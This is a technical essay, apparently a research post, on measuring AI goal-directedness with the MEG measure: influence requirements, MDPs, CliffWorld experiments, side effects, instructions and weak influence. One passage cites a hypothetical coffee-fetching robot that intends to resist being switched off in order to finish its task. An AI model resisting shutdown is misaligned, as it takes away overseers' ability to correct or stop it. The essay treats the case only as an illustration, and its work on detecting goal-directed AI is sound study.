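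An instrumental control incentive also requires that the decision can affect the variable. To test for one on a variable X, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent could choose its action's effect on X separately from all its other effects, and ask whether that choice would change the expected utility. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from D through X to a utility variable. Such a path runs through getting wet but not through the rain. In their own example, a system recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. It would benefit from control over the user's original opinions, but its posts come too late to affect those. It can have a control incentive on the clicks and on the opinions the user forms after seeing the posts.

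*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves the negative half of this result in nearly the same way as MacDermott and colleagues prove theirs. If no path leads from D to X, then X is independent of D given what the agent observes, so no action can change the utility through X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that intention obeys the same graphical criteria, even though intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy and control incentives concern what optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. An agent can't intentionally cause an outcome if there is no path to it, because the agent can't cause that outcome at all.

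A control incentive does not guarantee a positive MEG. The mouse that always gets the cheese has to control where it ends up, so it has a control incentive on its location. But it wants to be on the left only half the time, so no utility function of location alone predicts its moves. Its MEG with respect to its location is therefore zero, even though its move completely determines its location.

MacDermott and colleagues show that if some intermediate variables d-separate the decisions from a target, the score towards those variables is at least as high as the score towards the target. The mouse's location alone doesn't meet this condition, because the position of the cheese also connects the mouse's move to its success. The mouse's location and the position of the cheese together do meet it, and the score towards the pair is 0.69.

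### What other measures give when nothing can be affected

Two other measures of goal-directedness use different models of how an agent behaves. The papers that define them don't work out what happens when no policy affects the reward, but the answer follows from the definitions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which optimises something, as opposed to a device, which simply maps inputs to outputs. They start with equal odds and update on the observed behaviour. If M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent hypothesis and M_d its probability under the device hypothesis, then

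P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Their agents are ε-greedy. They choose one of the best actions except for a fraction ε of the time, when, in the usual version, they choose uniformly among all actions. If no action affects the reward, all actions are equally good, and the agent chooses uniformly whatever ε is. This agrees with MEG, although the model of behaviour is different.

Orseau and colleagues change the definition slightly, so that exceptions go only to actions that are not among the best. This makes it easier to average over ε, but when every action is among the best, no action receives the probability ε reserved for exceptions, so the probabilities add up to 1 − ε instead of 1. Averaging over ε then gives any behaviour over T steps the uniform probability divided by T + 1.

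The table shows both versions applied to twenty days with the umbrella, ten of them cloudy. The device model is a simplified form of the one Orseau and colleagues use. It learns from the record how often the person takes the umbrella on cloudy days and on other days.

| Behaviour | Supposed goal | P(agent), published version | P(agent), usual ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella exactly when cloudy | Staying dry | 0.85 | 0.92 |
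| Umbrella exactly when cloudy | Rain | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Umbrella on half the days of each kind | Rain | 0.26 | 0.88 |

The measure gives sensible answers for the person who responds to the clouds. But with the usual ε-greedy model, it may well count someone who tosses a coin each morning as an agent that wants rain. This is because the goal of rain predicts uniform behaviour, which fits a coin-tosser better than a device model that still has to learn the odds. The result depends on what the goal is compared with. MEG compares it with the uniform policy, so a goal that predicts uniform behaviour can never do better than that baseline.

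A trial by Orseau and colleagues shows the effect of leaving the uniform policy out of the comparison. A system moved at random in four directions for 100 steps on a grid where it could reach the possible goals. The total penalty was 141.6 nats for the device model and 144.1 for the agent model, which gave the system a 0.08 probability of being an agent. The uniform policy would have had a penalty of 100 · log 4 = 138.6 nats, lower than either model's.

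Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not test for a particular goal. They ask whether a policy is more likely to arise from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If rewards depend only on states and no action affects the states, then every policy is optimal for every reward function. Choosing an optimal policy at random is then the same as choosing any policy at random, so G = 1, which is the neutral value. Xu and Rivera similarly treat random choice as optimisation of a reward function that is zero everywhere.

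Rewards can also be given for transitions, and these rewards may depend on the action itself. Policies can then affect the reward even when they can't affect the states. But because the rewards for different actions are drawn independently from the same distribution, each action is equally likely to be the best, and G is still 1.

For rewards on states, this result requires breaking ties between optimal policies at random. Two kinds of sky and two actions give four deterministic policies for the umbrella. An algorithm that always broke ties in favour of taking the umbrella would produce the same policy for every reward function. That policy would have G = 4 and the other three would have G = 0, although none of them affects the reward.

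## How a Markov decision process shows what an agent can influence

An agent that acts repeatedly can influence more through its early actions than through its late ones, and it cannot change what has already happened. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such an agent with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The state has to include everything about the past that affects future states and rewards.

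MacDermott and colleagues turn an MDP with n steps into a causal influence diagram (CID). Each step t has a state Sₜ, a decision Dₜ and a utility Uₜ, and the utility function is the sum of the utilities. The diagram has four kinds of arrow:

- Sₜ → Dₜ, because the agent sees the current state before it acts.
- Sₜ → Uₜ, because the utility at each step depends on the current state.
- Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁, because the next state depends on the current one.
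- Dₜ → Sₜ₊₁, because the next state also depends on the action.

The first state has no parents. With three steps there are ten arrows: three into the decisions, three into the utilities, and four into the second and third states.

### What each decision can reach

Following the arrows forward from each decision in the three-step diagram gives this table.

| Decision | Within reach | Out of reach |
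|---|---|---|
| D₁ | S₂, U₂, D₂, S₃, U₃, D₃ | S₁, U₁ |
| D₂ | S₃, U₃, D₃ | S₁, U₁, D₁, S₂, U₂ |
| D₃ | nothing | everything else |

The first decision can influence the later ones because it changes the states the agent will respond to. No decision can influence U₁, which depends only on where the agent started. If a supposed goal concerned only the first state, every policy would score zero for it.

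No arrows leave the last decision, so it cannot affect the utility. A maximum entropy policy therefore chooses uniformly there for any value of β. As a result, the last decision adds nothing to the score, even if the agent always takes the same action there.

This means no policy can reach the general upper bound on MEG. With two actions and three steps, the bound is 3 · log 2 = 2.08, but the highest possible score is 2 · log 2 = 1.39. A uniquely optimal policy would reach the bound, but this version of an MDP never has one, because changing the last action doesn't change the expected utility.

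Other versions of an MDP avoid this. Gleave and Toyer let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, which adds an arrow from Dₜ to Uₜ. The agent can then influence the first utility, and its last decision affects a utility. Another version keeps the rewards on states and adds a final state with a utility but no decision. MacDermott and colleagues use this version in an example where a mouse makes two moves and a third state follows.

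### Arrows that make no difference

A missing path proves that an agent has no influence, but a path doesn't prove that it has any. Suppose that a lift has a button for closing the doors, and that the installers never connected it. In an MDP of the lift, the state records whether the doors are open, and the definition requires an arrow from pressing the button to the next state. But the probabilities are the same with and without a press:

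P(closed | open, press) = P(closed | open, no press)

There is a path from the decision to any utility that depends on the doors, so Proposition 3.3 doesn't apply. The score is still zero because the button is disconnected, which gives every policy the same expected utility. Connecting the button could change the score, whereas a missing path would keep it at zero for any probabilities.

Effects can also cancel out. If someone opens a window and a thermostat exactly replaces the lost heat, opening the window doesn't change the temperature, even though two paths lead from the decision to the temperature. The score for a warm room is then zero, but the score for a low heating bill may not be, because opening the window affects the bill.

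### Splitting the state into parts

An MDP puts everything about a situation into one state variable. In the example with two moves, the state includes the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The mouse can change its own position, so its moves affect the state. The diagram therefore has a path from the first move to any later utility, even one that depends only on the position of the cheese, which the mouse can't change.

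Splitting the state into two variables, one for the mouse's position and one for the cheese's, shows what the mouse can influence. The mouse's move has an arrow to the mouse's next position but none to the cheese's. No path of arrows leads from the move to a utility that depends only on the cheese's position, so Proposition 3.3 applies.

The same method separates an agent's position p from the weather w. Writing p′ and w′ for their next values and d for the action, the weather is out of the agent's reach if the probabilities split like this:

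P(p′, w′ | p, w, d) = P(w′ | w) · P(p′ | p, w, w′, d)

The weather may affect the position, as when a gust blows someone off course, but the position must not affect the weather. Otherwise, an action that has no effect on the next day's weather could still affect the weather after that. Suppose one side of a mountain is sunnier than the other. A hiker's choice on Monday decides which side they are on by Tuesday, and so what weather they get on Wednesday. The path runs from D₁ through the hiker's position at step two to the weather at step three.

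Splitting the state doesn't change any score, because the policies and their expected utilities stay the same. It only lets a reader identify some of the zero scores without a calculation.

### Working backwards from the last step

MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which comes from Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning, to find the maximum entropy policies in an MDP. Ordinary value iteration finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where there is no future to consider. The value of a state is the value of the best action in it, and the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to.

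Soft value iteration replaces the best action's value with a "soft" maximum. For β other than zero, the value of a state at step t is

Vₜ(s) = (1/β) · log(sum over actions d of exp(β · Qₜ(d | s)))

where Qₜ(d | s) is the value of action d in state s:

Qₜ(d | s) = E[Uₜ | s] + (sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, d) · Vₜ₊₁(s′))

At the last step the second term drops out. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · Qₜ(d | s)). (The published formula for Q conditions on the next state instead of the current one. This must be a misprint, since the agent has not reached the next state when it chooses.)

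If two actions have values 1 and 0, the ordinary maximum is 1. The soft maximum is 1.31 at β = 1 and 1.001 at β = 5. The soft maximum is higher because it equals the average value under the soft policy plus the policy's entropy divided by β. At β = 1, the soft policy takes the better action with probability 0.73, so the average value is 0.73, and the entropy adds 0.58.

The entropy term favours actions that leave more choices open later. Suppose a mouse can turn left into a room where both exits lead to cheese, or right into a room where only one of the two exits does, so that three routes lead to cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese could turn left half the time and choose evenly between the left room's two exits, which gives an entropy of log 2 + ½ · log 2 = 1.04. If it turns left two thirds of the time instead, each successful route has probability 1/3, and the entropy is log 3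 = 1.10. The policy found by soft value iteration approaches the second one as β grows.

In their proof, MacDermott and colleagues write that the most random optimal policy chooses uniformly among the best actions. This is true for a single decision but can be false for several, as the two-room example shows. The mistake does not affect their formula, which gives the right policy in the limit.

Their Algorithm 1 uses soft value iteration to calculate MEG:

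1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Use soft value iteration to find the predictor π_β.
3. Subtract the predictor's expected utility from the observed policy's.
4. Multiply this difference by a step size and add the result to β.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until β settles, then return the predictor's gain over the uniform policy.

The difference in step 3 is the slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β, so β always moves towards the single peak. If the agent can't influence the utility, the difference is zero from the start and β doesn't change.

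When the goal is unknown, Algorithm 2 adjusts the utility function along with β. In the simplest case, the utility function is a table with one number for each state. The algorithm raises the number for states the agent visits more often than predicted and lowers it for states the agent visits less often. If the table had a separate number for sunshine, that number would never change, because sunshine is equally frequent under every policy.

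### A terrace in the sun

In the following two-step example, worked out from the published definitions, an agent controls its location but not the weather. The agent starts indoors. It first decides whether to move to the terrace or stay indoors, and it moves with probability 0.95. At the second step the sun shines with probability 0.7, whatever the agent did. The agent then chooses between two actions, and this choice affects nothing.

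Let the first utility be zero. At the second step both actions are worth U₂, so the soft value of the state is U₂ + (log 2)/β. The value of the first action is therefore

Q₁(d) = E[U₂ | d] + (log 2)/β

The last term is the same for moving and staying, so it cancels out of the predicted probabilities. The table gives the results for four supposed goals.

| What is worth 1 at step two | Expected utility if it moves | Expected utility if it stays | Best β | Score |
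|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.7 | 0.7 | any | 0 |
| Being on the terrace | 1 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.49 |
| Being on the terrace in sunshine | 0.7 | 0 | 4.21 | 0.49 |
| Each of sunshine and being on the terrace | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.94 | 0.49 |

For the terrace, the best predictor also moves with probability 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, so β is log 19 = 2.94. The predictor's entropy is 0.20 nats, so the score is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. Starting from β = 1 with a step size of 5, Algorithm 1 updates β to 2.09, 2.39 and 2.56, and settles at 2.94.

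If the agent wants to be on the terrace in sunshine, moving gains it only 0.7 on average instead of 1. Dividing β by 0.7 exactly offsets this, so the predictions stay the same. The last row adds a separate reward for sunshine, which raises the expected utility of both actions by 0.7 and so changes neither the predictions nor the score.

An observer who didn't know the goal and took the whole state as the target would also get 0.49. This score shows that the agent is directed towards something in the state, but not whether that is the terrace, the sunshine or both. Scoring the two parts separately shows that sunshine alone accounts for none of the 0.49.

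### Why records of behaviour are not enough

Algorithm 1 compares two expected utilities. The same comparison arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where Gleave and Toyer describe how to compute each one. Averaging over recorded runs gives the observed agent's expected utility. For the predictor's, one runs soft value iteration and then follows the resulting policy forward through the environment. This second calculation requires knowing what happens after actions the observed agent may never take, in states it may never visit.

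Suppose an agent has moved to the terrace on every recorded day. In one possible world, it would have remained indoors if it had not moved there itself. In another, a caretaker takes everyone to the terrace at noon, so the agent would have ended up there anyway. The records are identical in both worlds, but the agent's score for being on the terrace is 0.69 in the first and 0 in the second. If someone kept the agent from moving there itself on a single day, where it ended up would show which world it was in.

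Even when the records include every action, a hidden cause can mislead the observer, as the clouds did in the umbrella example. If the modeller runs a policy of their own, each action depends only on the state and the policy's randomness, so a hidden cause cannot affect both the action and the outcome. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that their algorithms need no explicit causal model and that hidden confounders (causes shared by the action and the outcome) are not a worry. The modeller must still be able to run different policies in the environment and measure the variables that the utility depends on.

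One could estimate all the transition probabilities from records of the agent's behaviour if it had tried every action many times in every state, and if the state included everything that affects both its choices and their results. An agent that pursues a goal well rarely produces such records, because it avoids most of the actions one would need to see. One could observe those actions by running other policies, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for a company or a person.

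### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, the grid with a cliff along its top row. CliffWorld comes from seals, a set of environments for testing methods that learn rewards or imitate behaviour (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020, *seals User Guide*). The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is at the other end of the cliff. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended, towards the cliff. The reward at each step is +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

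The first experiment varied how often the agent acted at random instead of taking the best action. For each rate, the researchers calculated the score for the actual reward and the highest score that their neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, could find. They averaged several runs because the network's results depend on its random starting values.

| Rate of random actions | Score for the actual reward | Score found by the network |
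|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as expected. At a rate of 0.1, the network's score is already about eleven times the score for the actual reward. A score of 2.4 for a whole run means that some policy only 2.4 nats less random than the uniform one would earn as much reward as this agent. Presumably a random step near the cliff loses so much reward that a much less purposeful agent could earn the same amount by keeping away from the edge. The network's utility functions matched the agent's route far better than the reward did.

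The score for the actual reward rises again at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008, although a completely random agent would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues do not comment on this. The agent with a rate of 0.9 may have done slightly worse than a completely random one, which would also raise MEG. An agent that drifts along the cliff edge might well fall more often than one that wanders near the start. Alternatively, the algorithm may have stopped too early at 0.7 and 0.8, which would make those scores too low. Comparing the agents' expected rewards with that of a random agent would help decide between these two explanations. The network's random starting values can't be the cause, because this calculation doesn't use the network.

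The second experiment used optimal policies and varied the size of the goal, which extended from the corner along the top row and down the last column.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the actual reward falls overall, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four. A larger goal usually lets an agent act more randomly while still earning the highest possible reward. But it can allow less randomness if the new square is closer than the others, because an agent that heads for an old square then loses a point for every extra step and is no longer optimal. This could explain the rise, though the published results are not detailed enough to confirm it.

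### An experiment that would vary influence

Neither experiment tested the influence requirement, because a test would have to change what the actions do. The first changed how the agent chose its actions and the second changed the reward, but the wind blew with probability 0.3 throughout, so each action had the same effects in every run.

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a similar game on a grid of four rows and twelve columns, would be a convenient starting point. It has an optional slippery setting in which the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. This setting alone can't remove the player's influence, because even a player who always slipped could still choose between moving along a row and moving along a column.

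One could instead have the player's action take effect with probability c, and otherwise have the environment move the player in a random direction. The player has full control at c = 1 and none at c = 0, where every policy should score zero for every utility function of the player's position, even a policy that heads straight for the goal when c = 1. At each value of c, one would calculate scores for several fixed policies and for policies that are optimal at that value. Because the game ends when the player reaches the goal but the MDP defined above has a fixed number of steps, one would also add a state in which the player waits. Decisions made while waiting have no influence and add nothing to the score.

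In a variant, the player would lose control at only some steps. In a run of twenty steps with four possible moves, the last decision has no effect, so the highest possible score is 19 · log 4 = 26.3. If the player's actions had an effect only during the first ten steps, the maximum would be 10 · log 4 = 13.9, however predictable the player remained afterwards.

The experiment should also include something that the player can see but not affect. For example, each step could be sunny or cloudy with equal probability, and the player could move right in sunshine and left under cloud. Learning the weather would remove all uncertainty about the player's move, giving 0.69 nats of mutual information at each step. The score for sunshine should still be zero at every value of c.

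Since the zeros follow from a proof, a positive score would mean the calculation contains an error, not that the requirement is wrong. Such an error is a real possibility in larger environments, where MacDermott and colleagues expect to estimate the values of actions from samples. With few samples, an action that does nothing can appear to help, and the algorithm could then give a positive score for a goal the agent can't affect.

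## What influence alone does not settle: side effects, instructions and weak effects

A system scores above zero for an outcome only if it can influence that outcome. But most actions influence many things at once, and the system may care about very few of them. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always goes right. Every time, the mouse gets the cheese and leaves footprints on the right. Going right is the only best move whether the mouse wants the cheese or the footprints, so the score is 0.69 for both.

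### Side effects

The tie has a general cause. Take a single decision with two actions and nothing to observe. Let u₁ and u₂ be the expected utilities of the two actions under one supposed goal, and v₁ and v₂ their expected utilities under another, where u₁ ≠ u₂ and v₁ ≠ v₂. Then for both actions

v = a · u + b, where a = (v₁ − v₂)/(u₁ − u₂)

so the two goals differ only in scale, which never affects the score. A mouse that goes right with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 for cheese, for footprints, and for anything else whose probability depends on which way it goes.

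In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he can only light the fire or not, his MEG score is 0.69 for the insurance money and 0.69 for the loss of the car. The paper counts only the money as intended, because intention requires both that the agent can influence the outcome and that the outcome influences the agent's utility. MEG does not independently check the utility. The modeller supplies it as a hypothesis, and can score Bob for the car by adding an arrow from the car to a supposed utility. Finding out which outcome Bob wanted would take an experiment that changed what the fire could achieve.

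Ordinary variation is sometimes enough to tell a goal from a side effect. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability p and the mouse always follows it. A predictor based on the assumption that the mouse wants footprints on the right can do no better than predict "right" with probability p every time, so the score for footprints is log 2 minus the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p.

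| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Score for cheese | Score for footprints on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A side effect can score higher than the aim. Suppose a mouse can take any of three paths, two of which lead to cheese, and one of those two is muddy. If the mouse always takes the muddy path, it scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 for cheese and log 3 = 1.10 for muddy feet. It may like mud, or it may just be used to that path.

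Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a related objection, which they call granularity. They ask how one could distinguish a system directed at a goal from one directed at the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can claim to be objective. The muddy path example supports a weaker conclusion. Given the variables and the mouse's policy, the scores of 0.41 and 1.10 are matters of fact, but they do not determine which of the two outcomes the mouse is after. MacDermott and colleagues advise reading a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness.

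### A system's own actions

Every system influences its own actions, so the influence requirement can never rule out those actions as a goal. Yet almost anything can look goal-directed if its actions count as the outcome. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Its utility function could equal 1 if it does whatever it actually does in each situation, and it would then pursue its goal perfectly.

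Such a utility function usually has to depend on the situation as well as the action. When the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse that follows it goes left as often as right. The mouse therefore scores zero if the utility function depends only on its move, but 0.69 if it also depends on the cheese's position.

For a single decision, if the target variables are the system's action and everything it observed, the score is log n minus the policy's entropy. This is because setting the utility of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the system takes it makes the predictor at β = 1 identical to the system's own policy, and no prediction can be better. (If some actions have probability zero, the predictor can only get arbitrarily close to the policy.) The lopsided mouse always goes toward the cheese when it is on the left, but does so with probability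 0.6 when it is on the right. It scores 0.19 for cheese and 0.36 for its own actions, though the second score measures only how predictable the mouse is.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a utility function that rewards exactly that answer predicts every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token answer scores 100 · log 50,000 = 1,082, whether it is a sales pitch or gibberish.

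The modeller has to leave out of the target variables both the actions themselves and anything that merely records them. A file containing a transcript of the model's answer is an effect of the answer, and the score for the file would again be 1,082. A better target would be something that many different answers could bring about, such as whether the reader buys the product. The alternative, which MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to penalise complex utility functions. A list of what the creature does in every situation would then get a larger penalty than a short description such as "wants cheese", though the modeller would have to decide how heavily to penalise complexity.

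### Instructions

A system may influence variables that are not part of its goal, as in the cases above, but its goal may also include variables that it cannot influence.

Suppose someone tells an agent to go left or right, with equal probability, and the agent always obeys. The agent cannot affect the instruction, so it scores zero for the instruction alone. It also scores zero for its position alone, because it ends up on each side half the time, as a random agent would. If the target variables are the instruction and the position together, a utility function that is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't predicts every move, so the agent scores 0.69.

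MacDermott and colleagues require only that the agent can influence at least one of the target variables. When an agent takes an instruction as part of its input, the other variables can specify which result counts as success.

The table compares four agents that receive the same instructions.

| Agent | Position | Instruction | Both together | Obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
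| Always does the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three columns of scores allow any utility function of the variables named, while the last uses only the utility function that rewards obedience. An agent that ignores its instructions and always goes right scores as high on the pair of variables as an obedient agent, because a utility function of both variables need not depend on the instruction.

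Every deterministic policy scores 0.69 on the pair of instruction and position. The position reveals the agent's move, so the pair records what the agent observed and what it did, which brings back the problem of counting the agent's own actions. The instruction must be included to recognise obedience, but a high score on the pair is not enough to establish it. That requires scoring the specific goal of obeying. An agent that does the opposite of its instruction also scores 0.69 on that goal, but it scores −0.69 in the signed version of the measure.

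### Means to an end

An agent that influences a target only through an intermediate variable can score lower for that variable than for the target. For example, the mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese but 0 for its own position. The cheese's position plays the same role here as the instruction did above.

MacDermott and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives a condition under which the expectation is correct:

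If the variables S d-separate the decisions D from the target T, then MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

If the decisions add no information about the target once S is known, S scores at least as high as the target. They call variables like S pseudo-terminal goals. The agent may want them only as a means, but it behaves as if it wanted them for their own sake.

To prove this, take any utility function of the target, and give each value of S the average utility that follows from it:

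U_S(s) = sum over t of P(t | s) · U_T(t)

Because S separates the decisions from the target, P(t | s) is the same under every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so the two goals lead to the same predictions and the same score. The score for S is the highest over all utility functions of S, and U_S is one of them, so it can't be lower than the score for the target. (At one point the published proof has the inclusion between the two sets of predictors backwards, but the argument is sound.)

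Suppose a hatch opens with probability 0.9 if a mouse presses a lever and 0.1 if the mouse doesn't. An open hatch delivers cheese with probability 0.6, and a closed one never does. If cheese is worth 1, an open hatch is worth 0.6 and a closed one 0. A mouse that presses the lever with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 for the hatch and 0.19 for the cheese.

The score for the means can also be higher than the score for the end. A mouse that always goes to the same one of four squares, two of which have cheese, scores 0.69 for cheese and 1.39 for its location. Because the cheese is always in the same two squares, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets cheese only through its location.

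The theorem does not apply to the mouse's position when the mouse follows the cheese. D-separation requires every path to be blocked, and one open path runs from the mouse's move back through the cheese's position to the mouse's success.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed at next week's outcomes must also be directed at tomorrow's, so finding evidence of a goal doesn't require looking arbitrarily far into the future. This helps anyone watching for long-term plans, provided their description of tomorrow accounts for everything that connects the agent's actions to next week's outcomes. If the agent is following an instruction that also determines what counts as success next week, the description must include that instruction.

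The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a single step in a plan. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because each step is necessary for the coffee. But the robot's decisions don't affect the coffee only through the beans, since it also has to run the machine. An observer who measured only one step might therefore find a low score for something the robot intends.

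### Very weak influence

Influence comes in degrees, but a perfectly consistent agent's score may not depend on the degree at all. Suppose one action makes an outcome happen with probability ½ + ε and another with probability ½ − ε. If the outcome is worth 1, the predicted probability of the first action is

1 / (1 + exp(−2βε))

For any ε above zero, however small, a large enough β brings the predicted probability of the first action arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent that always takes that action scores 0.69. At ε = 0, the predicted probability is ½ for every β, and the score drops to zero.

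The jump occurs because the measure ignores the scale of utility. With ε = 0.001, the two actions' expected utilities differ by 0.002 if the outcome has utility 1. They differ by the same amount if the agent completely controls an outcome with utility 0.002. A measure that depends only on differences in expected utility, and ignores their scale, must give both cases the same score. It therefore gives the same score for every ε above zero, and if that score isn't zero, it jumps at ε = 0.

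The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* has the same property. For an agent able to choose the better action, the gain over random behaviour divided by the largest gain within its capabilities is

(½ + ε − ½) / (½ + ε − ½) = 1

for every ε above zero. At ε = 0 the fraction is 0/0, which has no value.

The example of voting supports accepting the jump. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that an average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In the states where a vote was most likely to matter, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. Someone who always votes for the candidate they want to win clearly has an aim, even though their vote has little effect. Similarly, a small chance of success is no reason to doubt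 that a surgeon is trying to save a patient who would certainly die without the operation.

The evidence for a goal comes from the choices rather than the results. We can learn almost nothing about one person's vote from who won the election. But if that person always votes for the candidate whose victory they supposedly want, each vote doubles the odds that they have that goal rather than voting at random, whatever the chance of a tie.

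The side-effect problem is more serious here, though. A person who just enjoys supporting a candidate votes the same way and gets the same score. If the goal also includes the effort of going to the polls, that effort easily outweighs the effect on the result. When a vote changes the candidate's chance of winning by 1 in 60 million, we would predict that the person stays home unless the victory is worth more than 60 million times the effort.

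A more practical objection is that a small modelling error can create or erase the influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that whether to include a weak causal link in a graph depends on how precise the description needs to be. Leaving out an effect of 1 in 60 million is harmless for most purposes, but it changes the voter's MEG score from 0.69 to 0.

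It is just as easy to make the opposite error and find influence where there is none. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a modeller tests whether umbrellas cause rain by handing them out at random on 10,000 of 20,000 days. The frequency of rain on days with umbrellas will typically differ from the frequency on days without them by about half a percentage point, and the two will be exactly equal in only about 0.6 per cent of such experiments. If the modeller treats the measured difference as a real effect, someone who carries an umbrella every day will almost always score 0.69 for goal-directedness with respect to rain.

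Programs that infer causal graphs from data face the same difficulty. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) explains that guarantees for unlimited data are not enough when the sample is finite, so researchers also assume that real dependences exceed some threshold. In one finite-sample guarantee, the threshold is about 1/√n for n samples. Detecting the effect of a single vote by comparing results alone would take more than a million billion elections. Gelman and colleagues instead calculated that effect from election forecasts, by multiplying the chance that a voter's state is necessary for victory by the chance that the vote there is tied.

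An upper limit on β would smooth out the jump. With a limit of 10 and an outcome worth 1, the agent that always takes the better action scores 0.57 at ε = 0.1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.001. But the voter's score then falls below one ten-millionth, and doubling the utilities changes the scores. It seems better to keep the jump and ask how we know that the influence exists. The voter's 0.69 is credible because we know that officials count votes, but a 0.69 that rests on a difference of half a percentage point between two estimated frequencies is not credible.

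### Measuring the amount of influence

A separate measure can show how much influence lies behind a score. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. This capacity is the highest mutual information between the two that any choice of action probabilities can produce. Empowerment is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses, and it grows with the control the agent can perceive. A person who can make one of their own neurons fire, but never perceives the result, gains no empowerment from it.

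To compare empowerment with MEG, one lets the channel end at the target variable instead of the agent's senses. The table does this for the two actions with probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε, in nats. (Klyubin and colleagues use bits; one bit is 0.69 nats.)

| ε | β needed to predict the better action with probability 0.99 | MEG of always taking it | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
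| 0.1 | 23 | 0.69 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 2,298 | 0.69 | 0.000002 |
| 0 | none is enough | 0 | 0 |

For small ε the capacity is about 2ε², so it shrinks smoothly to zero as ε does. The capacity describes the agent's situation, not its behaviour. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has zero MEG but the same capacity as one that always takes the better action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, write that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the action probabilities that give the maximum to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do, and notes that the formula contains no goal.

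Janzing and colleagues call capacity "potential influence" and the mutual information in actual behaviour "factual influence". They prefer factual influence for measuring causal strength, partly because the effects of rare actions are hard to estimate. For goals, potential influence is the relevant kind. The mutual information between action and cheese is zero for the mouse that always goes right, because its action never varies. But it would have missed the cheese by going left, and its score is 0.69.

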